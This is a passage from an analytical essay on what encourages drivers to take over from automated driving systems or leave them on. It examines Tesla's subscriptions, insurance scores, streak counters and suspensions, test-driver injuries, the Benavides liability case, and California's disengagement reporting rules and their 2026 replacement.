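A fired manager has an interest in showing that the workload was impossible, but some of the claims should be easy to check because Tesla will have records of how many drivers and managers it employed in Houston and how many hours they worked. The complaint blames the crash on understaffing, but the mistakes Medrano describes making that night came after the collision. They are evidence of a poor emergency response and offer little evidence of why the car hit someone or whether its driver could have prevented it.

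The lawsuit is also weak evidence about takeover instructions. The Next Web says the Houston drivers were part of the Rodeo team, which it describes as deliberately getting cars into danger and intervening at the last possible moment. In Business Insider's investigation, the critical intervention drivers reported being told to act only to prevent a crash, while others had more freedom. Some of the 38 drivers may have had that instruction, but being on the team doesn't prove it.

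### Injuries to test drivers

Test drivers can be hurt even when nothing hits the car. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026) describes an August 2026 TechCrunch review of injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. The review found at least 24 injuries to test drivers for Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, in 2024 and 2025. Most involved sudden braking or swerving, and the injuries included whiplash and sprains.

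Some of the injuries to test drivers were serious. One Waymo test driver needed 175 days off work after the car braked hard for children in its path. Another heard a crack when the spinning steering wheel caught their hand. Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries for 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. In Phoenix, a driver was off work for more than 150 days after a car braked for unexplained reasons.

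Zoox's drivers said their modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, sometimes for debris that didn't exist. In what they call a "nogo" event, the whole automated system shuts down and the car stops abruptly, even at high speed.

Zoox replied that it takes injuries seriously, that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its fleet had driven. Waymo told TechCrunch that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it had driven with human operators. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose as the companies, especially Waymo, expanded and drove more test miles, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the cars drove more roughly. Some of Waymo's injuries also happened in its depots rather than on the street.

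The injuries come partly from the opposite problem to the one in Tempe, where Uber's software held back emergency braking because of false alarms. A car that brakes hard as soon as it detects something protects pedestrians better, but it also jolts the driver at every false alarm.

SlashGear, BGR and Gizmodo describe the injuries, but none reports that drivers changed when they took over. A driver who has had whiplash might take over sooner the next time, but that is a guess, and the effect would probably be small. Even if all 24 injuries had occurred over only ten million miles, that would be about one per 400,000 miles, too rare to affect most decisions. To avoid an injury, a driver would also have to take over before the car slams on the brakes for debris that isn't there, and the driver usually can't see that coming.

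The exception is a place where the driver has felt the car brake for no reason before. The driver has a strong reason to switch the system off shortly before reaching it, because the driver would suffer any neck injury from the braking, whereas most of the harm from a crash falls on others. A reviewer who replays the takeover and looks only for collisions would class it as unnecessary, and might tell the driver to leave the system on next time.

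## What encourages private drivers to leave the system on?

In the threshold rule, k stands for the drawbacks of taking over, and it ought to be small for a private driver. Nobody replays the driver's takeovers or complains that they came too early. The driver has no shift to finish and can leave the system off for a month without explaining why. Restarting Tesla's Full Self-Driving takes one button press, according to the company's August 2026 release notes, which Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026) reproduces.

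When private drivers take over, they lose some of the convenience they have paid for. But TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) notes that they are always responsible for the drive, however much of it the software does. Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, tells them to stay attentive and be ready to take over at all times.

A driver who is held responsible for a crash and loses little by braking should take over readily. Many Tesla owners do, though often for reasons that have little to do with safety.

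### Why Tesla owners take over, and why some wait

For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and de Winter interviewed 103 users of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of the current system. They recruited these users through online forums and owners' groups, and 91% were men.

Fear and distrust led to many takeovers. One driver braked for slowing traffic about 80% of the time, despite being "pretty sure" the car would stop. After another driver took over, a passenger said that the car would have made the turn but that it looked scary. Nordhoff and de Winter accept that some of these takeovers may have been unneeded, but that doesn't make them mistakes if the threshold for taking over is low.

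Some drivers also left the system off for long periods because they distrusted it. After one car suddenly braked from 80 to 40 mph on an interstate in perfect weather and was nearly hit from behind, its owner didn't use the system for about a month. Others switched it off in unfamiliar cities or left it off until the next software update.

Other people's reactions can also give drivers a reason to take over, even when the chance of a crash is close to zero. One driver did not expect the car to hit a woman walking her dog, but turned the system off near her because they worried she would see it make a stupid turn. Some took over because drivers behind them were honking or might get angry. Several drivers' spouses refused to ride with the system on, and one wife mentioned divorce papers.

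The interviewers asked people why they did or didn't disengage, but classified only the reasons for disengaging, so the reasons for leaving the system on come from individual remarks. One driver said you want the system to learn and don't want to take over if you don't have to. Another tested the car on a stop sign at 45 mph and let it run through. Tesla's critical intervention drivers described something similar, but nobody had asked this driver to do it. A third, waiting to turn right, suspected that the car would drive at a woman standing by the crosswalk, but left the system on until the light changed and the car turned towards her.

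Some drivers found ways to correct the car without switching the system off. When the car hesitated at a junction or roundabout, they pressed the accelerator to make it go. One driver hovered a hand over the steering wheel because touching it could end automated control by accident. This avoids an unneeded disengagement, but the driver must then grip the wheel before steering away from a hazard.

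These remarks show that some drivers have these habits, but not how common the habits are. People who join online forums about experimental software are probably keener than most owners to see what it does. The software was also much worse then, and one driver had never got more than about a kilometre without having to intervene. Owners of current cars get fewer scares, so fear probably prompts fewer takeovers now, and drivers have more time to become complacent.

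### How drivers adapt to attention reminders

Carmakers use warnings and penalties to keep private drivers watching the road. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) examines how drivers respond to these measures over time. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people, each for a month. None of them had used a system like Autopilot before. Together they drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 alerts, about one every three miles.

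An alert began silently, with a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, usually within about 15 seconds, the car added warning tones. In the last stage it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the silent stage | 793 | 1,104 |
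| Same, per 1,000 Autopilot miles (estimated) | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated further | 38 | 9 |
| Same, per 1,000 Autopilot miles (estimated) | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Silent alerts rose by 39%, while escalated alerts fell by 76%. Part of the rise in silent alerts came from extra driving, since silent alerts per mile rose by only 26%.

Drivers seem to have learned how long they could ignore the road before anything unpleasant happened. In the seconds around a silent alert, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and doing other things each rose by nine points. After an alert ended, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in week 1.

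The reminders were a poor measure of attention. The sensor in the wheel detected turning force rather than touch, so 52% of the silent alerts came when drivers already had a hand on the wheel. Some drivers applied the force with a knee. The alerts also drew drivers' eyes away from traffic, because the message appeared on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent alert and 56% during it.

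Lockouts worked better, but mostly for drivers who rarely needed them. Ten of the 14 drivers were never locked out, and one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip. But even the driver with 12 lockouts began to respond faster, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that the penalty deters serious misuse.

That conclusion is plausible, but it is based on very few people, and the study had no comparison group that drove without reminders. The analysis also covers only the moments around alerts, so it can't show how attentive drivers were over a whole trip. Newer Teslas monitor the driver with a cabin camera, so resting a knee on the wheel shouldn't be enough to prevent alerts.

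### What subscriptions, discounts and streaks reward

Owners also respond to money and to what the car displays. Some of Tesla's incentives reward drivers for paying attention, but others reward them for using the system or just for not taking over.

| Incentive | What earns the reward or avoids the penalty | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription | Nothing, since the fee is flat | Use, weakly |
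| Insurance discount | More miles with the system on | Use |
| Daily streak | Using the system on consecutive days | Use |
| Intervention-free streak | Driving on without intervening | Not taking over |
| Strikeouts and suspension | Responding to warnings in time | Attention, as the car measures it |

**Subscriptions.** In January 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company would stop selling the system for a one-time fee (O'Kane, 2026, *Tesla will only offer subscriptions for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) going forward*). The US price is $99 a month, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions*. Owners pay the same however far the system drives, so a takeover costs them nothing extra. They may use it more to get their money's worth, but they can also cancel if they get tired of correcting the car. Tesla therefore has to keep persuading people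 that the system is worth having, which gives it a reason to advertise how much they use it.

**Insurance.** Lemonade, an insurer that charges by the mile, halves its rate for miles driven with Full Self-Driving on. It uses data from the cars to tell automated driving from manual driving, according to Claims Journal (2026), which reported the launch in January. If the normal rate were six cents a mile, a driver who took over for half a mile would pay an extra 1.5 cents, too little to make anyone risk a crash. But over 10,000 miles the discount would be worth $300, enough to affect whether a driver switches the system on. Some of the Tesla users in the interviews turned it off when they were too tired to supervise it, and the discount gives them a financial reason to leave it on.

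Lemonade justifies the discount by citing Tesla's figure that miles driven on the system are twice as safe. If that is right, rewarding use could prevent crashes. But a person was watching during those miles and sometimes took over, so some of the safety is due to the supervisor. A driver who has stopped watching gets the same discount.

Tesla also sells insurance, and its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* offers a bigger discount the more a customer drives with the system on. According to Electrek, an earlier version gave up to 10% off certain coverages to customers who used the system for at least half their driving. Near the end of the month, a driver at 49% could have a stronger incentive to leave the system on under that cutoff than under a per-mile discount.

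The newer version uses a driving score out of 100. Tesla's *Safety Score* 3.0 counts every mile on the system as 100 and scores manual miles on how the person drives. Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026) reports that this applies in states such as Arizona, Illinois and Texas, but not in California, Florida or seven other states where Tesla sells insurance. If an owner scores 85 when driving manually and drives 1,000 miles a month, half of them on the system, the average is 92.5. Driving one more of those miles manually after a takeover lowers it by only 0.015.

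The score ignores the first five seconds after the system disengages, so a driver who brakes hard to avoid a crash doesn't lose points for it. This rule is sensible because without it the score would penalise the most important takeovers. The score also falls when the car shuts the system off because the driver isn't paying attention. Such a shutdown multiplies the predicted number of collisions by 1.18, down from 1.32 in version 2.2, which Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* describes. Tesla's insurance therefore gives drivers a small incentive to pay attention, which has weakened since version 2.2.

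In April 2026, BusinessGhana's *Tesla adds streaks other stats* described a new Tesla app that counts how many days in a row an owner has used the system. Jalopnik's *Tesla Gamifies The Advanced Driver-Assistance Software It Wrongly Calls 'Full Self-Driving'* compared this to Snapchat's streaks and predicted that owners would use the software even more. The streak doesn't discourage takeovers, though, because a driver can take over repeatedly in a day and still keep it.

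A later feature does discourage interventions. According to the August release notes, drivers can see how far they have travelled without an intervention and their longest intervention-free streak. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Now Celebrating Drivers Who Rack Up Big FSD Milestones* (2026) had already reported badges and digital confetti at 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 miles. In *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026), Tesla celebrated an owner who travelled more than 2,700 miles across the United States with no interventions.

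A driver at 4,990 miles who sees a car edging out of a side road has to choose between braking and keeping the streak. The invented driver described earlier had a threshold of 0.000625. If losing the streak felt as bad to that driver as losing 100, k would rise from 20 to 120 and the threshold would rise fivefold, to about 0.003. The driver's reluctance to brake would also grow with the streak, just as the driver was getting used to a system that hadn't needed help for thousands of miles.

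The streak is the worst-designed incentive of the group because a takeover that saves a cyclist ends it, just as an unneeded one does. However, no study has measured whether streaks delay takeovers, and many owners will ignore the confetti. The streak may also be easy to game. According to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*, it counts miles in which nobody touches the brakes or steering wheel. On that description, pressing the accelerator at a junction wouldn't end it. Tesla congratulates owners for not intervening, although in the same release notes it warns them not to become complacent and asks them to select a reason after taking over.

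**Suspensions.** Tesla gives a "strikeout" when a driver ignores several warnings and the system shuts off for the rest of the trip. The Australian version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Subscriptions* sets out a one-week suspension after three or five strikeouts, depending on the car. Taking over doesn't count against the driver. This is the only incentive in the table meant to make drivers pay attention.

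Tesla's suspension policy has become more lenient. When Tesla announced suspensions for the beta software, five forced disengagements, or strikes, led to a two-week ban, according to InsideEVs. In September, Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025) reported that Tesla had cut the time a strike takes to expire from seven days to 3.5. Under that rule, a driver who gets one strike every four days, or about 90 a year, never loses access.

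A suspended owner may also keep paying for the system. InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* describes an owner who complained that Tesla was still charging him about $100 a month. A week of the subscription is worth about $23 at the US price, so the inconvenience is probably the larger part of the penalty.

Penalties can lead drivers to switch the system off when they want to do something it penalizes. One interviewee switched it off to speed past other cars, then back on, to avoid being locked out for going too fast. A driver who wants to read a message could do the same, and would then be looking at a phone with the automation off. Drivers also resent mistaken warnings. Another interviewee, who already had two strikes out of five, said the camera sometimes misread where they were looking.

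### Who answers for a crash with the system on?

The leading American case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on April 25, 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot and bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

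Tesla argued that McGee was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists the award against the company as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

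Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the judgment thrown out or, failing that, the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would leave about $128 million in punitive damages.

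Even if the verdict survives, it puts most of the responsibility on the driver. Another jury could divide responsibility differently for newer software with a cabin camera. But the verdict does establish that a maker can't rely on the driver's inattention to excuse it completely. In Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the test driver.

### Would drivers take over sooner if the maker had to pay?

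The threshold rule suggests the opposite, at least for the driver's own decision. If the invented driver's personal loss of 50,000 were all money owed to victims, and the maker became liable for a third of it, the driver's threshold would rise by 40%, from 0.000625 to 0.000875. The real change would probably be much smaller, because liability insurance already pays much of what drivers owe, and drivers would still face their own injuries, guilt and risk of prosecution.

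The effect could be much larger if the maker paid only for crashes that happen with the system on. A driver who took over and failed to avoid the crash would then bear the whole loss, while one who did nothing would bear only part. Let A be the driver's loss from a crash with the system on and B the loss from a crash after taking over. With s and r as before, taking over is worthwhile when

p > (k + rB) / (A − (1 − s)B)

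If B is 50,000 and the maker pays half of the loss with the system on, A is 25,000 and the threshold rises to about 0.0017, nearly three times the original. If the maker pays four-fifths, A is 10,000 and the denominator is zero. A driver who cared only about that loss would then never take over, even if a crash were certain, because one takeover in five fails and leaves the driver to pay the full 50,000.

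Real drivers also want to avoid being hurt, so they would still brake. But the calculation shows why liability shouldn't switch to the driver at the instant of takeover. The maker could remain liable for a few seconds afterwards, much as Tesla's Safety Score disregards those seconds. This would also remove any reason for a maker to have its software hand back control just before an impact.

Makers would also respond to liability, and their response could matter more than drivers'. Few drivers will think about how a jury might divide the blame as a truck pulls out in front of them, but a maker's lawyers have years to consider it. A company that pays for missed takeovers has a reason to shorten the silent stage of its alerts or stop celebrating intervention-free streaks. The Chamber of Commerce evidently expects some effect on design, since it objects that the verdict would impose a duty to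 adopt non-standard features. Making the company share the cost would probably make drivers more attentive, provided that those who took over didn't lose the company's protection.

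## Do published disengagement rates reward holding back?

Tesla's streak counter shows an owner how far the car has driven without an intervention. California published similar information about whole companies. Starting in 2014, it required every developer with a testing permit to report its disengagements once a year, and anyone could divide a company's test miles by its disengagements to get a score. Each takeover that had to be reported lowered the score, even if the car would have handled the situation without it. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026.

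### What companies had to report

Each report covered the twelve months to the end of November and was due by January 1. Under the California Code of Regulations, companies listed the automated miles that each car drove each month. For each disengagement, they gave the type of road, who or what had ended automated control, and the cause in plain language. They did not have to report what would probably have happened if the driver had done nothing.

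A close call and a minor correction therefore count the same in a rate calculated from these reports. In October 2021, a test car from the developer Pony.ai hit a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its system shutting down, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). A shutdown like that counts as one disengagement, and so does a driver's decision to brake early for a pedestrian.

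The reports left out private roads, simulation and testing in other states. They also left out cars running under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. A growing share of the test miles had nobody at the wheel. The California State Assembly counts 4.192 million of the roughly 9 million test miles as driverless in the most recent year the DMV has published.

### How outsiders used the reports

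The California DMV wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies", but people have compared them anyway. The 2018 figures below come from AECCafe's *State reports show that robot cars aren’t ready for public roads*, with the last column recalculated where necessary.

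| Company | Automated miles | Reported interventions | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 1.25 million | 76 | 16,447 |
| Cruise | 447,621 | 86 | 5,205 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 1,749 | 1,194 | 1.5 |
| Uber | 26,899 | 70,165 | 0.4 |

On these figures, Waymo's cars drove about 43,000 times as far between interventions as Uber's. No plausible difference in software explains a gap that large. Uber had evidently counted almost everything, and the article called its total "whopping".

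Campaigners also use disengagement rates to judge safety. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes Uber's robotaxi plans, pointed out that Uber's partner Nuro averaged 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 the year before.

Companies with good disengagement rates have publicised them while playing down the measure. Waymo (2019) noted that its rate had fallen in a year when its mileage in California more than tripled, but also called for "a wider array of data points beyond disengagements alone". FenderBender's *Self-Driving Car Startups Question Data Mandate* (2020), summarising a Reuters story, reports that other developers considered the reporting requirement neither a relevant nor an accurate way to measure technical progress. Waymo had much less reason to complain than a company with a poor rate, which has an obvious motive for criticising the measure.

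### How the definition changes the score

A company's published disengagement rate depends heavily on which disengagements it counts. Waymo reported 124 disengagements in about 636,000 miles in California between December 2015 and November 2016. According to a note in the same filing, quoted in Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, the cars switched in and out of automated mode many times a day. Waymo wrote that the disengagements it left out of the 124 numbered "in the many thousands" a year and that the vast majority were routine.

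Uber's figures came from internal documents leaked to the press in March 2017. Morris (2017) reports in *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* that drivers took over once every 0.8 miles in the week ending March 8, but only once every 200 miles to prevent a serious accident. Uber called the latter takeovers "critical", which meant that the driver had kept the car from hitting a person or causing more than $5,000 of damage, according to SiliconANGLE's *Leaked documents show Uber’s self-driving car fleet is prone to accidents* (2017).

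The broader figure covered most takeovers, but perhaps not all. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* (2017) says the figure left out accidental disengagements and those at the end of a journey. But Uber told Anand that its disengagements could include handovers towards the end of a trip.

The table compares the two companies. Waymo never gave an exact number for its routine disengagements, so the second row assumes a total of 10,000.

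| What the figure counts | Miles per event |
|---|---|
| Waymo, disengagements it reported to California | 5,130 |
| Waymo, all disengagements, if there were 10,000 | 64 |
| Uber, critical takeovers | 200 |
| Uber, nearly all takeovers | 0.8 |

Waymo's reported disengagement figure is about 6,400 times better than Uber's broadest one and about 26 times better than Uber's figure for critical takeovers. Comparing the two companies' broad counts puts Waymo ahead by about 80 times. Waymo was well ahead on all of these measures, but the size of its lead depends almost entirely on how disengagements are defined.

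Press coverage used the comparison with the widest gap between the two companies. IBTimes UK's *Alphabet's Waymo '5,000 times better' than Uber at autonomous driving, statistics show* attributes both companies' numbers to California's DMV, but Anand points out that Uber had not yet filed a report there. The article's 20,354 miles for Uber match the leaked mileage for a single week. The headline apparently compared Waymo's safety-related disengagements over a year with nearly all of Uber's disengagements over a week.

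Disengagement rates also depend on the road. In the same week of March 2017, Uber's cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions on a busy street in Scottsdale, Arizona, and 1.3 miles on a loop at Arizona State University. A manager could have almost doubled the company's average miles between interventions by moving every car from the street to the loop.

Even a single company's figures can jump for reasons that probably have little to do with its software. According to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, Apple's cars disengaged about once every 1.1 miles in 2018 and once every 118 miles in 2019 (64 times in 7,544 miles). Software rarely gets 100 times better in a year, so Apple had probably changed what it counted, where it drove, or both.

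### Koopman's case against the metric

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, argues on his blog, Safe Autonomy, that publishing disengagement rates could make testing more dangerous. He says a company can easily improve its rate without improving its car. It can circle an empty block at 4 a.m. in good weather instead of crossing Pittsburgh's 446 bridges in a blizzard. It can also encourage its drivers to wait a little longer before taking over.

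Developers keep most of their results secret, so journalists rank them by the one number that is public, the disengagement rate. A company whose next funding round might depend on that number then has a reason to let the system keep driving in borderline cases. Koopman thinks people under competitive pressure could convince themselves that waiting to take over was probably safe enough. He doesn't accuse anyone of holding back on purpose.

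In one of his examples, a test car is about to run a red light late at night. Managers have told the driver that the disengagement numbers need to look good. The driver sees no cross traffic and lets the car go through. Nobody gets hurt, and the disengagement rate improves because the driver didn't take over.

Koopman also points out that good decisions can make the rate worse. A company will probably see more disengagements if it begins testing in the rain or retrains its drivers to take over sooner. An investor who looks only at the rate would think less of the company for either decision.

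### Two fleets with the same software

An invented example shows how large the reward for holding back could be. Two fleets run identical software for 100,000 miles each. Each fleet's cars attempt 100 doubtful manoeuvres, such as starting a left turn a little late, and five of these would end in a crash if the driver did nothing. Fleet A's drivers take over all 100 times, while Fleet B's take over only 20 times and miss one of the five dangerous cases. The example assumes that every takeover works.

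| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 100 | 20 |
| Crashes prevented | 5 | 4 |
| Crashes | 0 | 1 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Same, counting only takeovers that prevented a crash | 20,000 | 25,000 |

Fleet B scores five times better but has the only crash. A manager who reviewed the takeovers individually could even conclude that Fleet B's drivers had better judgement, because one in five of their takeovers prevents a crash, compared with one in 20 of Fleet A's.

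One of the 80 manoeuvres that they let continue ended in a crash. The invented driver who feared a rebuke would tolerate about that risk, but a driver who counted the whole loss from a crash would take over once the risk reached 1 in 6,700. With the costs from that earlier example, Fleet A's 80 extra takeovers cost 9,600 in total, allowing for the small chance that a takeover causes a crash. They prevent a crash that would have cost 1,000,000.

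Crash reports wouldn't reliably expose Fleet B either. A fleet that averages one crash per 100,000 miles has about a 37% chance of driving that far without any. Fleet B would then have both the better disengagement rate and no crashes to report.

In the last row of the table, both companies replay their takeovers in a perfect simulator and leave out the unneeded ones. Most of the penalty for caution disappears, but Fleet B still comes out slightly ahead because the needed takeover that its drivers missed isn't counted.

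Waymo filtered its takeovers in roughly this way, though with an imperfect simulator. Koopman, who is suspicious of the practice, imagines a driver who takes over near a pedestrian and a simulation showing that the car would have missed the pedestrian by one inch. A company that counts only simulated collisions would leave out this takeover, and Koopman thinks it should count. He is right, but filtering also removes much of the incentive that worries him, since a driver can take over early without hurting the company's score. California could count every takeover and penalise cautious drivers, or it could let companies filter and rely on their simulators. Outsiders couldn't safely use either rate to rank companies.

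### Why a falling rate may not mean a safer car

The two fleets differ only in their drivers, and a simple formula separates the drivers' contribution from the car's. Let n be the number of situations per 100,000 miles that need a takeover, h the share of them in which the driver takes over in time, and u the number of unneeded takeovers. If drivers start every disengagement, the number reported is

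d = nh + u

This is 5 × 1 + 95 = 100 for Fleet A and 5 × 0.8 + 16 = 20 for Fleet B. The published rate is not enough to calculate n, which matters for deciding whether to remove the driver, or the number of missed takeovers, n(1 − h), which matters for the safety of testing.

Zhao and colleagues make much the same objection in words. They call unneeded takeovers false positives and unnoticed dangers false negatives, and argue that both change as the software develops. Better software probably makes drivers worse at recognising when to take over, for the reasons given in research on complacency.

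Suppose an update reduces n from 5 to 4 in Fleet A. The drivers relax, so h falls from 1 to 0.7 and u falls from 95 to 40. The fleet now reports about 43 disengagements instead of 100, and its score rises from 1,000 miles to about 2,300. But missed takeovers rise from zero to an average of 1.2 per 100,000 miles. Testing has become more dangerous even though the car has improved, and the disengagement rate doesn't reflect the added danger.

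A bad update is also slow to show up in the rate. Zhao and colleagues point out that a forecast based on past figures won't reflect it until failures occur. California's reporting added to the delay, as the DMV didn't announce the figures for the year to November 2025 until February 20, 2026, when the oldest miles were more than 14 months old.

### Did publication change what drivers did?

Koopman's examples and the two fleets are hypothetical. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the rate gives companies an incentive to improve the number rather than safety, but they don't measure the effect. None of this shows that any test driver waited longer to take over because California would publish the result.

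The circumstantial evidence is mixed. Uber tracked miles per intervention in Arizona, which didn't require companies to release such data, so managers evidently cared about the number even without a public ranking. The clearest accounts of drivers learning to hold back come from Tesla's Project Rodeo, but California's disengagement reports never covered driver assistance systems, and Tesla's engineers had their own reasons for wanting late takeovers.

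The reports contain some evidence that publishing disengagement rates does not strongly discourage interventions, including the cautious instructions to drivers that Khan and colleagues noted. Uber reported 70,165 interventions for 2018, which a company desperate to look good would be unlikely to do. But the companies that report very large numbers may have the least to lose. Apple, for example, filed most of the disengagements for 2022 and had no robotaxi service to promote.

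My best guess is that publishing disengagement rates changed which takeovers companies counted more than it changed when their drivers took over. An employee can reclassify a takeover in a minute without putting anyone at risk, whereas getting hundreds of drivers to wait longer takes training, and the waiting eventually causes a crash.

A good test would compare how early one company's drivers took over in California and in another state, with the same software and similar roads. Another would compare how common unneeded takeovers were before and after the reports ended. If publication made drivers hold back, these takeovers should have become more common afterward, but companies no longer have to publish the figures needed to check.

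### What the reports were good for

The best defence of the reports is that they provide most of what outsiders know about how often test drivers took over, and why. Even Koopman concedes that the rate was really the only measure of progress available. California collected the reports every year, from as many as 58 permit holders at the peak, and published them.

Published rates could also show changes within one company, if it kept counting the same way. Waymo reported one disengagement every 5,596 miles in 2017. At that rate, its 2018 mileage would have produced about 223, far more than the 76 interventions in the table. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2018 figure covers only takeovers by test drivers. If drivers started two-thirds of all disengagements in 2018, the improvement was about twofold rather than threefold, which is still too large to be luck.

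Nuro's disengagement rate moved in the other direction. The company reported 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, compared with about 77 expected at its 2024 rate. Chance can't explain that difference either. Nuro might have moved to harder streets, installed worse software or told its drivers to be more careful, and those explanations have very different implications for safety. The rate alone can't show which is right, but the increase gives a regulator good reason to ask.

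A company can also use disengagement trends to plan its road testing, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. They fitted software reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's public data and used them to forecast future disengagements.

The California DMV initially wanted to keep the reports. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (April 2025) proposed collecting them every month and using them to discuss problems with manufacturers. Companies would have had to report any takeover that the driver thought appropriate, even if a simulation later showed it was unnecessary. This would have made the counts more consistent, but it would also have increased the penalty for caution, since Fleet A could no longer have left out its 95 unneeded takeovers.

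### What replaced them in 2026

The California DMV changed its mind about disengagement reporting after hearing from the industry. According to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters wanted to report system failures instead because they feared having to report large numbers of routine disengagements unrelated to safety. By the final version, the DMV had concluded that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

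That verdict is too harsh on the old reports, but fair for the rankings people made from them. The department cites relevance and workload as reasons for the change. It doesn't mention that the metric may have discouraged drivers from taking over, which seems to me the better reason.

The new rules became final on April 28, 2026, and gave companies 120 days from the effective date before the new reporting duties began. The table summarises them, using the department's explanations and the California State Assembly's overview.

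| Report | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably |
| Hard braking | In automated mode, the car brakes harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve or drive it |
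| Crashes | Any crash in California that federal rules require the company to report |
| Notices of noncompliance | A police officer reports an alleged traffic violation by the car |
| Mileage | Automated miles driven each month |

Several of these reports also cover commercial services, which never had to file disengagements. Hard braking applies only to testing.

### Can companies still improve the new numbers by holding back?

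Under the new rules, a precautionary takeover no longer counts as a disengagement unless it responds to a system failure. A driver who brakes because a truck is drifting in its lane therefore doesn't raise the company's published disengagement rate. For drivers, this is the most important improvement in the rules.

Some reward for holding back remains. A failure counts only if the driver takes over, so if a driver notices a malfunction, waits, and sees the car recover, the company doesn't have to report it. This incentive affects far fewer decisions than the old rate did, but waiting is particularly dangerous in those cases.

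Reclassification looks like the bigger weakness. Suppose a car with working sensors and no software fault misjudges a gap in traffic, and the driver brakes. The company could call this a system failure because the car wasn't driving reliably, or it could argue that nothing malfunctioned and the software made a poor choice. The reporting categories include software issues and the actions of other road users, which suggests that the department intends the definition to cover more than broken parts. But a company that read the definition narrowly might report none of Fleet A's 100 takeovers, including the five that prevented crashes.

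The Tempe crash shows how hard it is to distinguish a system failure from a design limitation. Uber's software lost track of Elaine Herzberg's movement while working as designed. If the driver had braked in time, one engineer might have reported a failure and another a limitation.

California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026) requires companies to report every failure that leads to a takeover, "irrespective of the results of simulations", so they can't use simulation to remove a failure from the count. This resolves Koopman's one-inch example if the company accepts that a failure occurred. The department can also request sensor data from the 30 seconds before a failure, but it will find it harder to ask about a takeover that the company decided not to report.

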